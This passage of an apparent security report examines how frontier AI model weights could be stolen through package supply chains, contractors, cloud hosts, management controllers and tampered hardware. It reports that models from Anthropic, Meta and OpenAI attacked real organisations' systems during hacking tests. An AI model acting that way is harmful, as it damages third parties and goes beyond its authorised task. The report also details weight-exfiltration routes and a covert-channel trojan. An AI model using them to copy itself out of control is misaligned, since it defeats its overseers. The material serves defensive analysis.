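Six weeks later the TanStack packages reached OpenAI by a different path. TanStack used trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a package if the project's release process presents a short-lived token. This is safer than a permanent publishing password that someone might steal. But the attacker got code from an unapproved contribution to run inside the release process, and used the process's identity to publish 84 malicious versions in about six minutes. TanStack points out that nobody reviews individual releases under this arrangement, so any code running in the process can publish.

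According to reports collected in *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages*, by Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, ThaiCERT, the malware could also create valid attestations, which are signed statements of how and where a package was built. If so, a customer who checked a malicious package's attestation would have found it valid. The attestation would also have been accurate, because the package did come from TanStack's pipeline.

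The malware ran on two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers then got into some of the internal source-code repositories those employees could open and took a limited amount of "credential material". The repositories also contained certificates for signing OpenAI's apps. OpenAI isolated the devices, ended login sessions, replaced the credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code.

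This is the closest any of the 2026 cases came to a frontier developer's weights, going by the victims' accounts. A thief can learn from internal code where a company stores things and how its systems connect, and stolen credentials may give access to some of those systems. OpenAI said the attackers took no code, and it did not describe any access to the systems that train or serve its models, so a thief would probably have needed several more steps to reach the weights.

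OpenAI had planned to finish revoking its old macOS certificate on 8 May, and the attack that exposed the replacement began on 11 May. The company had also responded to the Axios incident by introducing stricter settings for installing packages, including a minimum package age. It was still rolling them out in stages, and the two affected devices hadn't received them. OpenAI said the new settings would have prevented the download.

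On 13 May, two days after the attack, OpenAI reported no evidence that its production systems, intellectual property or user data had been compromised. This was the company's own finding, although an outside forensics firm took part in the investigation. Two days may be too soon to be sure. Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company that was also a victim, wrongly believed at that point that it had replaced every exposed credential. This doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong, but its early statement deserves less weight than a later independent review would.

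### Mistral and LiteLLM as publishers

The same campaign also hit Mistral and affected more than 170 packages in one day, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The TanStack malware was a worm that searched for other packages its victim had the right to publish and released infected versions of them. After it reached a Mistral developer's device, malicious versions of the company's libraries appeared on npm and PyPI. Customers use these libraries to connect their programs to Mistral's models, and they had reason to trust a package that carried Mistral's name.

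The attackers mainly gained the ability to publish packages as Mistral. The company's investigation found no impact on its infrastructure. If so, the attackers did not get close to its weights, but this account again comes from the victim. A mistake by the attackers also limited the harm. The npm versions relied on a file that didn't exist, so their malicious code could not run. The PyPI version worked, but only on Linux.

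The PyPI version was easier to tell from a genuine release than the TanStack packages were. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), a public security advisory, notes that Mistral's repository contained no matching code and no record of a release, because the upload had bypassed the usual pipeline. A customer could have spotted this by comparing the package with the repository. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never loads Mistral's library.

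LiteLLM had already been compromised in March, and it believes the attack came through Trivy, a program its build pipeline used to scan software for known flaws. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, an analysis by the software security company JFrog, explains that the pipeline always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking it. When attackers published a malicious version of the scanner, LiteLLM's pipeline ran it. The attackers then apparently used stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI.

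The compromise of Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM used, put the passwords and cloud keys of LiteLLM's users at risk, even though most of them had probably never thought about Trivy. In August, eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reported security researchers' estimate that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, but this doesn't mean that anyone used them. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were safe because it specified exact versions of its dependencies.

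LiteLLM sends requests to models through their developers' APIs. A thief who steals the API keys can use the models at someone else's expense but can't download their weights. The other credentials on the same machines were a greater danger. How close they brought an attacker to any weights depended on who owned the machine, and the companies breached through these packages included contractors to AI developers.

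### Why stolen credentials outlast the package

Registries can remove a malicious package within hours, but any credentials it has already sent to the attackers keep working until they expire or their owner cancels them. The victim has to identify and replace every credential the malware could have reached. If a machine exposed 50 credentials and the security team had a 98 per cent chance of replacing each one, independently of the others, the team would have only about a 36 per cent chance of replacing all 50.

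The TanStack malware ran on Grafana Labs' build machines on 11 May, and the company replaced the credentials it thought were affected but missed one. Three days later, according to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), an attacker used that credential to begin copying all of the company's code repositories. The attacker demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. Its staff learned of the demand on 16 May and took until late the next day to confirm that they had replaced or suspended every credential the attacker might have reached. The company said that the attacker did not get into customers' production systems. Mandiant, a security firm it hired to check, found no evidence of tampering in the software Grafana Labs delivers to users.

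Grafana Labs could check its code for tampering and undo the attacker's changes, but it could not take back the repositories the attacker had copied, just as an AI developer could not take back stolen weights.

LiteLLM's second compromise shows that a leaked credential can remain usable for months. On 27 May an employee accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to a system the company used to run AI agents. LiteLLM quickly noticed, replaced the file and identified the keys it needed to cancel, but it never cancelled the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

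The system that key unlocked held a token that let AI agents propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The token belonged to an owner of the company's account on GitHub, the service that hosts its code. Because nobody had restricted the token to the agents' task, it gave the attacker control over all the company's repositories. The attacker then collected tokens belonging to two engineers, waited eleven days, and changed the release pipeline to take its source code from a lookalike repository.

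LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. The controls the attacker got past look much less independent in the fuller timeline than in LiteLLM's first account of the incident, because the owner's token led to the engineers' tokens and also let the attacker override the protections on the code. Requiring two people to approve a release adds little if one break-in can yield both people's credentials.

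The malicious version stole credentials from the machines it ran on and installed tools to control them remotely. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it 27 minutes after it appeared on PyPI, which kept the exposure short. The attack did not affect customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release, and LiteLLM has not suggested that it reached any model's weights.

After the March attack, *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, by the company's chief executive, Dholakia, described a new pipeline with isolated testing, signed images and trusted publishing, so there was no longer a permanent publishing password to steal. These changes addressed the method used in March, when the attackers uploaded packages without going through the pipeline. In October the attacker used the pipeline itself, and LiteLLM acknowledged that it had "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

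## Contractors, service companies and cloud hosts

Contractors, service companies and cloud hosts already hold some of what a developer wants to protect, because they need it to do their work. A tampered package, by contrast, has to get onto the developer's machines before an attacker can use it to steal anything.

Suppliers get access to a developer's data or systems in several ways. An analytics firm supplies code for the developer's web pages that makes each visitor's browser send data to the firm. A contractor gets a login to the developer's systems, or the developer sends it files. A tester gets a key that lets its software query a model. A cloud host owns the machines, so it doesn't need a login. Logins and keys can keep working after the job ends. Every supplier also has its own suppliers, whose names the developer may never learn.

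| Supplier | What it can usually reach | What a weight thief would gain | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics and support firms | Customers' names, email addresses and account details | Material for deceptive messages | Mixpanel, 2025 |
| Data-labelling contractors | Training tasks, instructions and methods | Knowledge of how the developer works and names things | Mercor, 2026 |
| Outside testers | Unreleased models, through questions and answers | Use of the model, but no copy | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
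| Cloud hosts | The weights, in storage and in memory | A copy | Fireworks AI, 2026 (customers' unfinished models) |

These arrangements are typical, but a supplier's line of business is only a rough guide to its access. A support firm that can reset employees' passwords is more dangerous than a tester with a tightly limited key.

### Customer data and training methods

In November 2025 an attacker stole a dataset from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI paid to track use of the website for its API (the interface through which other companies' programs use its models). The attacker got in through a deceptive text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). The dataset held users' names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details and account numbers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025)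 says the attacker took no passwords, API keys, payment details or conversations.

The stolen data would have helped a weight thief very little, because the people in it were mostly OpenAI's customers, who have no access to the weights. The delay in sharing it with OpenAI is more instructive. Mixpanel noticed the intruder by 9 November but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November, so for 16 days OpenAI could not see for itself what the intruder had taken. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel and said it would raise its security requirements for all vendors.

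Data contractors know more about a developer's work. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to write and grade the examples from which models learn, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Someone who reads a developer's instructions to these experts can learn which skills the developer wants in its next model and what it considers a good answer. A rival would pay for that information, and someone trying to steal weights might find project names and working habits in the same files.

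Mercor was a victim of the March 2026 LiteLLM compromise. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), Mercor told the experts whose personal details the intruder had downloaded that the intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March. The malicious LiteLLM versions had been available for only part of 24 March.

It is less clear what the intruder learned about the AI developers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. The article also cited unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and secret projects. After a three-month investigation with outside specialists, Mercor (2026) described the effect on customers' information as "very limited", because many customers have the experts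 work on the customers' own platforms.

Mercor had a strong commercial reason to play down the damage from the breach, and its customers' behaviour gives mixed evidence. Meta paused all its work with the company indefinitely, according to a Wired report relayed in Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. In June Mercor said that all the frontier laboratories had increased their work with it in recent months. Two weeks later, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still described Meta as a customer Mercor had lost because of the breach. Both accounts can be true only if Meta had come back or Mercor does not count it as a frontier laboratory.

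### Using a model without holding its weights

Someone with permission to query a model can send it text and get text back, while the weights stay on the developer's servers or its host's. The developer can withdraw that permission later, but it can't withdraw access from someone who already has the weight files. A thousand-token answer is about four kilobytes of text, and two terabytes of weights are 500 million times larger. Ordinary answers also don't contain any weights.

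Most outside testers need only query access to the model. They often get it before the public does, and sometimes to a version without the usual safeguards, because their job is to find out what malicious users could do with the model.

In April 2026 a small group in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release to selected organisations. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because of its skill at hacking. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group used the login of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They then guessed the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg's source said the group used the model regularly but not for hacking, and the group backed up its story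 with screenshots and a live demonstration.

The group could query the model but reportedly did not obtain its weights. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

Fortune (2026), again drawing on Bloomberg, reported that the group guessed the model's location partly from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor. If that is right, and if LiteLLM is right about how its own breach began, the compromise of a security scanner led to the breach of LiteLLM, then to the breach of Mercor, a recruiter of experts, and finally helped reveal the location of a closely restricted model. The information about naming habits, which would look harmless in a list of stolen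 data, was useful because someone already had a contractor's login that apparently gave more access than the contractor needed.

A testing company's security can also fail when no thief is involved. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were supposed to attack invented targets in sealed environments, but the environments had a working internet connection. Irregular, an Israeli testing company, ran the environments for all three developers, according to ComplexDiscovery.

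Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection in Anthropic's case to a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner. Anthropic found three such incidents when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). In OpenAI's case, the models attacked a real website that happened to share its name with the exercise's fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape", meaning that the models did not break out of a properly closed environment, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that no issues remain open.

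Accounts differ on how many incidents to attribute to Irregular. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* begins its list of incidents with the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a test. ComplexDiscovery treats the OpenAI case at Irregular as a separate incident, disclosed on 4 August, which is consistent with what OpenAI said.

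The models in these tests harmed third parties, and nobody stole anything from the three developers. But the incidents show that three rivals had trusted the same small company, Irregular, so one kind of mistake affected all of them. An intruder at such a company might find keys to several developers' unreleased models in one place. The developers had reason to trust Irregular, since one of its founders, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report that the security levels come from.

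### What a cloud host can see

A developer that rents machines will normally encrypt the weights in storage and when sending them over a network, so someone who steals a disk or taps a cable can't read them.

This kind of encryption protects the weights only until the model is run. The server then fetches the decryption key, decrypts the files and loads the weights into the memory of its accelerator chips. The chips need the unencrypted weights for their calculations, so on ordinary equipment the weights stay readable in memory for as long as the model is in use, which for a popular model is day and night.

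A cloud host controls the computers that run the developer's model. If several customers share a computer, a program called a hypervisor decides which parts of the memory each can use, and whoever controls the hypervisor can usually read all of it. If the developer rents the whole computer, there may be no hypervisor, but the host still runs the equipment that starts, stops and repairs the machine remotely, and its technicians can open the case. A large model has to be split across several chips, so reading one chip would give a thief only part of the model, but the host controls all of them. A popular model also runs as many copies at once, and a thief could get the full weights from any one of them.

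Many developers keep their decryption keys in the cloud host's own key service, which gives the host both the encrypted files and the means to decrypt them. A developer can instead keep the key elsewhere and release it only to approved servers. This protects the files while they are not in use, but once a server has the key, the host could use its control of that server to access the decrypted files. Confidential computing, which keeps memory encrypted during use, is meant to prevent this.

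Besides the weights, a host can see how many machines a model needs, how much data goes in and out, and which accounts log in from where. Unless the developer takes extra steps, users' questions and the model's answers pass through the same memory as the weights. The host also produces many of the logs a developer would check for signs of theft. If somebody copied the stored files from one part of the host's network to another, the developer's own monitoring might never detect it.

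In some arrangements, the host also runs the model. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, sells access to models from many developers. According to Amazon's documentation, Amazon copies a developer's software into accounts that Amazon staff operate and the developer cannot enter. This is meant to keep customers' questions private from the developer, but it also prevents the developer from inspecting the place where its weights are kept.

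Even where a large host is able to see a customer's data, it forbids its staff to look, requires approval before an engineer may access the data, and records each access. It would lose a lot of business if it broke these promises. But the host writes and enforces these rules on its own machines, so an intruder who gains enough control of its systems may be able to bypass the rules.

### Fireworks AI

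The most direct public case of models being exposed at a host involved non-frontier models at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. In early October 2026, Fireworks disclosed that someone had used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. Then, on 23 October, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that housed its research machines. A day later they went through that provider to Fireworks' own development machines and ran a job that exposed more customer data, according to the company's account in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

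Fireworks found that the intruders had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, links this to the stolen credentials in early October. Inc. Russia lists model weights among the data from the later attack through the cloud provider. The difference matters because only the later attack came through Fireworks' own host. For its customers, though, Fireworks was the host in both attacks.

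Fireworks mostly serves open-weight models, so the unfinished models were probably customers' adaptations of weights that anyone can download, and worth much less to a thief than a frontier model. The incident still shows that criminals who break into a hosting company can come within reach of its customers' models.

The attackers may not have been looking for model weights. Fireworks said the attacks belonged to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to language models and resell it. Greig reports that Google's investigators found victims whose fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. Criminals can evidently make good money from access alone, without having to move terabytes of files or find computers that can run the models. An intruder at a host is therefore more likely to ignore the weights, though one who came for access and found a valuable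 model could presumably decide to steal it.

In its first notice, the company reported no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. The company corrected this about a month later.

One of the customers was Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool. According to a Cursor statement reported by Inc. Russia, an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks, then used credentials from the exposed data to publish a malicious extension. A break-in at a company that runs models thus led to tampered software for programmers, the same kind of attack that had reached OpenAI's employees in May.

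### The Microsoft intrusions

Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when hackers working for two different states broke into its systems within a year of each other. A frontier developer would expect better security from a company of that size than from Fireworks, which was four years old.

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft links to China began reading email hosted by Microsoft. Microsoft's services accept a login token if its signature is valid, and the group had obtained one of the signing keys. This let it create tokens in other people's names and log in without a password or second login step. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work for organisations' accounts too. The group accessed the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce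 secretary and the US ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

In an April 2024 report, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts that studied major incidents, concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after the manual replacement process contributed to an outage, and it had no alarm to warn that an old key was still in use. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, and it was able to do so only because it paid extra for more detailed logs.

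Microsoft also could not establish how the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, later realised it had no evidence for it, and corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. If a host cannot find out how it lost one of its own most sensitive secrets, a customer has little hope of finding out how its weights were stolen from that host.

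In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed a separate intrusion by the Russian intelligence group behind the SolarWinds operation. The group had guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication. From there it took over an application with broad permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems and read the email of senior executives, security staff and legal staff for weeks. In March Microsoft added that the group was using secrets from those emails to try to gain further access, and had reached some of Microsoft's source code.

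Neither group is known to have accessed a model's weights. Both mainly read email, which Microsoft runs separately from the machines it rents out. In the Russian case, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the customer-facing systems it hosts were compromised. Researchers at the security company Wiz argued that the stolen signing key could have given access to several other Microsoft applications, but Microsoft called that speculative. The intrusions are therefore good evidence that states can get into a top-tier host, and weaker evidence that they could have reached a customer's chips from there. Discouragingly, the failures included an unretired key and a forgotten test account, which any security review looks for.

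### Large hosts and young developers

None of this proves that a developer would be safer without a large host. The big cloud companies employ thousands of security staff, have defended themselves against states for well over a decade, and can spread the cost of a new protection over millions of customers. AI developers, by contrast, are young companies that have grown very fast.

OpenAI's record supports the hosts' side of the argument. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people as saying that some employees began warning about the company's security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Anyone at the company who could open its code could also see the technical details of many projects. In August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, which is a vigorous response but also suggests that there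 was a lot to do. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and is among the most targeted organisations in the world. The assessment that Daily Sabah relayed in December also supports the hosts' side, because it put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

A developer that rents from an excellent host still has its own weaknesses as well as the host's, because a thief can come through either. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a given year a thief has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the weights through the developer's own systems and, independently, a 2 per cent chance through the host. The combined chance is 1 − (0.90 × 0.98), or 11.8 per cent. If the developer ran everything itself, the 2 per cent would go, but its staff would have to take on networks, buildings and machines that they had never managed before. If that raised the developer's own figure from 10 to 15 per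 cent, leaving the host would make theft more likely. Leaving would reduce the risk only if the extra work added less than 1.8 percentage points.

For a developer with security like OpenAI's, hosting its own model weights is probably riskier today than using a cloud host. That could change as developers improve their security, because the risk from their own weaknesses would fall while the risk from the host stayed the same.

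One drawback of a large host, which these figures don't reflect, is that it may hold several developers' weights along with the secrets of banks and governments. A state can therefore justify spending far more on breaking into it than into any single laboratory, and one breach could expose several models.

The argument also applies only to hosts that are better at security. Even the largest hosts differ, since the Board found that other cloud companies had safeguards for their signing keys that Microsoft lacked. Demand for computing power has also led developers to rent from much newer firms. OpenAI, for instance, has signed large contracts with CoreWeave, which began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency-mining business. A developer that chooses such a firm because it has chips available can't assume that its security matches Amazon's or Google's.

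## Chips, firmware and data-centre equipment

A developer that moved from a cloud host to its own servers would still depend on the companies that designed and built them. An AI server contains chips, circuit boards and low-level software from many firms. Some of these parts handle the unencrypted weights, and others control the parts that do.

### What each part of a server can reach

When a server loads a model, a network card receives the encrypted files. The host processor, a general-purpose chip that runs the operating system, usually decrypts them for the accelerators. According to Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), accelerators keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the chip.

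| Part | Its job | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Does the model's arithmetic | Handles them in readable form |
| Accelerator memory | Stores the weights while the model runs | Holds them in readable form |
| Host processor | Runs the operating system and loads the model | Usually handles them in readable form during loading |
| Network card | Moves data between machines | Handles them in readable form if the developer doesn't encrypt the traffic |
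| Drivers | Let the operating system control the accelerators | Can read them, because drivers run with very high permissions |
| Firmware | Starts and controls each component | The same as the component it runs on; the motherboard's firmware can also alter the operating system |
| Management controller | Lets administrators run the server remotely | None in normal use, but it can alter software that has access |
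| Power and cooling controls | Keep the equipment running | None in normal use; they can interrupt service |

A thief also has to get the weights out of the server. A tampered memory chip would hold readable weights but couldn't send them anywhere without using another component. A network card both handles data and connects to other machines, which makes it more dangerous than it might seem. To speed up training, many AI data centres use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read and write another's memory through their network cards without involving the other machine's processor. A card with malicious firmware could misuse this ability to read other parts of the memory, unless the server restricts which areas the card can reach.

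The network carries more weight data during training than when a model is answering users' questions. When accelerators answer questions, they mostly send each other intermediate results, which are much less useful to a thief. In training, several common methods split the weights among many machines, which send one another pieces of them at every step. Some companies now train a single model across several data centres, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept the traffic between the sites.

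Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most serious for an AI data centre. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, where most security software can't monitor it. Malicious firmware can also survive an operating system reinstall or a disk replacement, so an intruder could still control a server after a security team has wiped it.

Power and cooling equipment is the least useful to someone trying to steal weights. An attacker who took over the cooling could shut down a data centre but would not get a copy of anything. The main exception is a side-channel attack, in which an attacker measures a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report that draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts, says that today's AI hardware is probably poorly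 defended against these attacks. A tampered power unit would be a good place to take such measurements, but the attacker would still have to get the encrypted files, so this route is much harder than taking over the host's software.

### The management controller

A data centre may contain thousands of servers, and administrators can't walk over to each one that crashes. Most servers have a baseboard management controller for this reason. It is a small separate computer on the main circuit board, with its own processor, software and usually network connection. An administrator can use it to view the server's screen, type as if at its keyboard, restart the server or replace its firmware. Some of these functions work even when the server is switched off.

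An intruder who takes over the controller gets the same powers. The controller doesn't normally handle the weights, but it can change how the server starts and what software it runs. The intruder could use this to take over the operating system, then wait for the server to decrypt the weights.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the chipmaker's security researchers tested part of this route. They found 18 flaws in widely used controller firmware from AMI, an American company that supplies many server makers, and wrote working attacks for nine of the flaws. Starting from the controller, they took control of the server's operating system without any of its passwords. The firmware also lacked several protections that have long been standard in ordinary software, which made the attacks easier.

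The test server was a fairly easy target because its disk was unencrypted and Secure Boot, a check that allows only approved software to start, was off. A well-run laboratory would presumably use both protections. However, the researchers confirmed they could switch Secure Boot off from the controller, so a developer can't rely on that check alone. AMI has since fixed the flaws. NVIDIA says its DGX H100, a server built for AI work, also relies on a management controller.

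Attackers have already exploited CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's controller firmware that lets someone bypass the controller's login remotely. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw scored 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale. It quoted the security firm Eclypsium, which said an attacker could control the server, install malware, tamper with firmware or permanently disable motherboard components. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists the affected products as AMI's MegaRAC firmware, in version 12 before release 12.7 and version 13 before release 13.5, and nine products from the storage company NetApp. Eclypsium's list of affected machines included the HPE Cray XD670, a server with eight NVIDIA accelerators.

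On 25 June 2025 CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. It gave federal agencies three weeks to apply the fix or stop using the product. According to the flaw's public record, MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass*, CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control of the affected component. CISA did not say who had used the flaw or against whom, and nothing public suggests that an AI developer was a victim.

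The flaw had been public since March, so operators had more than three months to protect themselves. Firmware fixes often take a long time to reach servers because AMI sends them to server makers, and each maker has to adapt them to its own machines before customers can install them. Many operators also delay firmware updates because installing them may require taking the server out of service. A developer that rents its machines has to rely on the host to install the fixes, and may not know that the machines contain AMI's software.

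An attacker still has to reach the controller. Operators can make this difficult by putting controllers on a separate management network with no internet connection, as NVIDIA recommends. But that network connects to the controllers of many servers, so an intruder who gets into it may be able to attack more than one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, warns that a compromise of these management systems can spread across a whole cluster.

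Attackers could also use a management network to move weights out of a data centre, and IAPS lists it among the possible routes. Management ports commonly run at one gigabit per second. Even at a tenth of that speed, a thief could send two terabytes in about two days, and a cap on the main network's outgoing traffic would not slow the transfer. The developer would have to limit and monitor both networks.

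### Flaws in accelerator software

AI companies often run each job in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from other programs. Containers on the same machine share one operating system, so a mistake in the software that sets them up can let a program escape. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the accelerators and does some of this work with very high permissions.

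In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in this toolkit. On a machine shared by several customers, a malicious customer could have used it to escape their own container, take full control of the machine, and steal the other customers' data and models. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10 (*CVE-2025-23266*, 2025). The flaw affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, according to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025).

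Nobody is known to have used this flaw in an attack. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* records that CISA knew of no exploitation on 18 July, the day after the flaw became public, though that is weak evidence about what happened later. A few months earlier, Wiz had used similar flaws to access customers' data on two cloud services, Replicate and DigitalOcean, so the problem went beyond one release of one program.

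A frontier developer can avoid sharing servers with other customers by renting whole servers, and most developers probably do this for their best models. But a developer's own jobs may still share a server. If an engineer's experiment installed a malicious package from a public registry, a container flaw could let that package reach weights loaded by another job. Developers have good reason to keep experimental code off any server that holds valuable weights, even when both belong to the same team.

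Shared accelerators can also leak data without a container escape. Guo and Tomlinson note that if a system doesn't properly clear an accelerator's memory after one customer's job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. This might expose fragments of a model, but rebuilding a large model would take many fragments and a way to put them in order.

An attacker could do more damage by taking over NVIDIA's release process, because customers install its drivers with very high permissions on the machines that run their models. In February 2022 Lapsus$, the criminal gang that later claimed to hold Mercor's data, broke into NVIDIA and stole a large amount of internal material, including two certificates for signing software. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used them to make malware look like NVIDIA software. TIME's *Every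 AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, on gangs' success in reaching NVIDIA's intellectual property.

There is no public evidence that the intruders altered any NVIDIA product. The expired certificates would also have been of little use against most AI servers, which run Linux. But the theft shows that criminals could reach valuable secrets at a company whose software runs in most AI data centres.

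### The record of deliberate tampering

States have secretly weakened equipment before selling it. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service jointly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The two agencies had the company build machines whose codes they could break. The Germans sold their share in the 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the arrangement in February 2020, using the CIA's internal history, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later confirmed that foreign intelligence services had controlled the company.

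Crypto AG's customers could not have found the weakness by comparing their machines, because it was part of the design. Buying from a neutral country did not protect them either. The operation took decades and required control of a whole company, which would be much harder to arrange at a chipmaker as large and closely watched as NVIDIA. A small firm that makes one component for AI servers would be a more realistic target.

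States have also tampered with equipment after it left the factory. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, described in a 2010 internal document how its staff intercepted network equipment on the way to customers, installed implants, repacked it and sent it on. Edward Snowden leaked the document, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in 2014. A leaked NSA catalogue that Der Spiegel published in December 2013 included implants for the startup firmware of Dell and HP servers.

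An attacker can intercept a delivery without the manufacturer's help, but has to know which one to intercept. Frontier developers order so many servers that the deliveries are hard to hide, but the volume also makes it hard to predict which machines will hold the best model.

A more famous case remains in dispute. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips on motherboards made for Supermicro, an American server company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The story said the chips worked through the management controller. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the report in unusually specific terms, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published further allegations in 2021, but nobody has publicly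 produced a tampered board.

Supermicro hired an outside investigations firm, which found no malicious hardware. *Supermicro finds no evidence of China spy chip infiltration* (Afifi-Sabet) reports that the firm tested a representative sample of motherboards, including the type in Bloomberg's story, boards sold to the companies it named and newer products. This is good evidence against widespread tampering, but much weaker against tampering with a few chosen boards. If one board in 1,000 carried an extra chip and inspectors examined 50 at random (both figures invented), they would have about a 5 per cent chance of picking a bad one.

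The Supermicro story is a poor basis for judging the risk, given the denials and the lack of any physical evidence after eight years. The method it describes is also awkward, because an extra chip can be photographed, whereas altered firmware in the existing management controller could achieve much the same thing and leave the board looking normal.

Claims about hidden radios in Chinese power equipment are also unconfirmed. Schneier's *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* quotes a Reuters report that US officials had found undocumented communication devices in some inverters and batteries. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and could not establish how many products the officials had examined. The inverters were for renewable energy, not data centres. A hidden radio in a power unit could help an attacker cut the power, but the unit would have no weights to transmit.

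In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) showed that a tampered chip can leak a model. They built a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in a device's design, and assumed the target was a small wireless device that runs an AI model. The Trojan reads the model's weights from memory and hides one byte in the opening signal of each Wi-Fi transmission. Ordinary receivers still accept these transmissions. An attacker within range, typically 30 to 50 metres indoors, collects the bytes and reassembles the model.

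The Trojan increased the logic in the test design by only about 1 per cent. Reception errors corrupted some of the weights, but the models tolerated some errors, and the attacker could reduce them by collecting the whole set several times and taking the most common value for each bit. With a good connection, the largest of the four test models leaked within two hours.

The test models were tiny compared with a frontier model. The number of transmissions an attacker needs is

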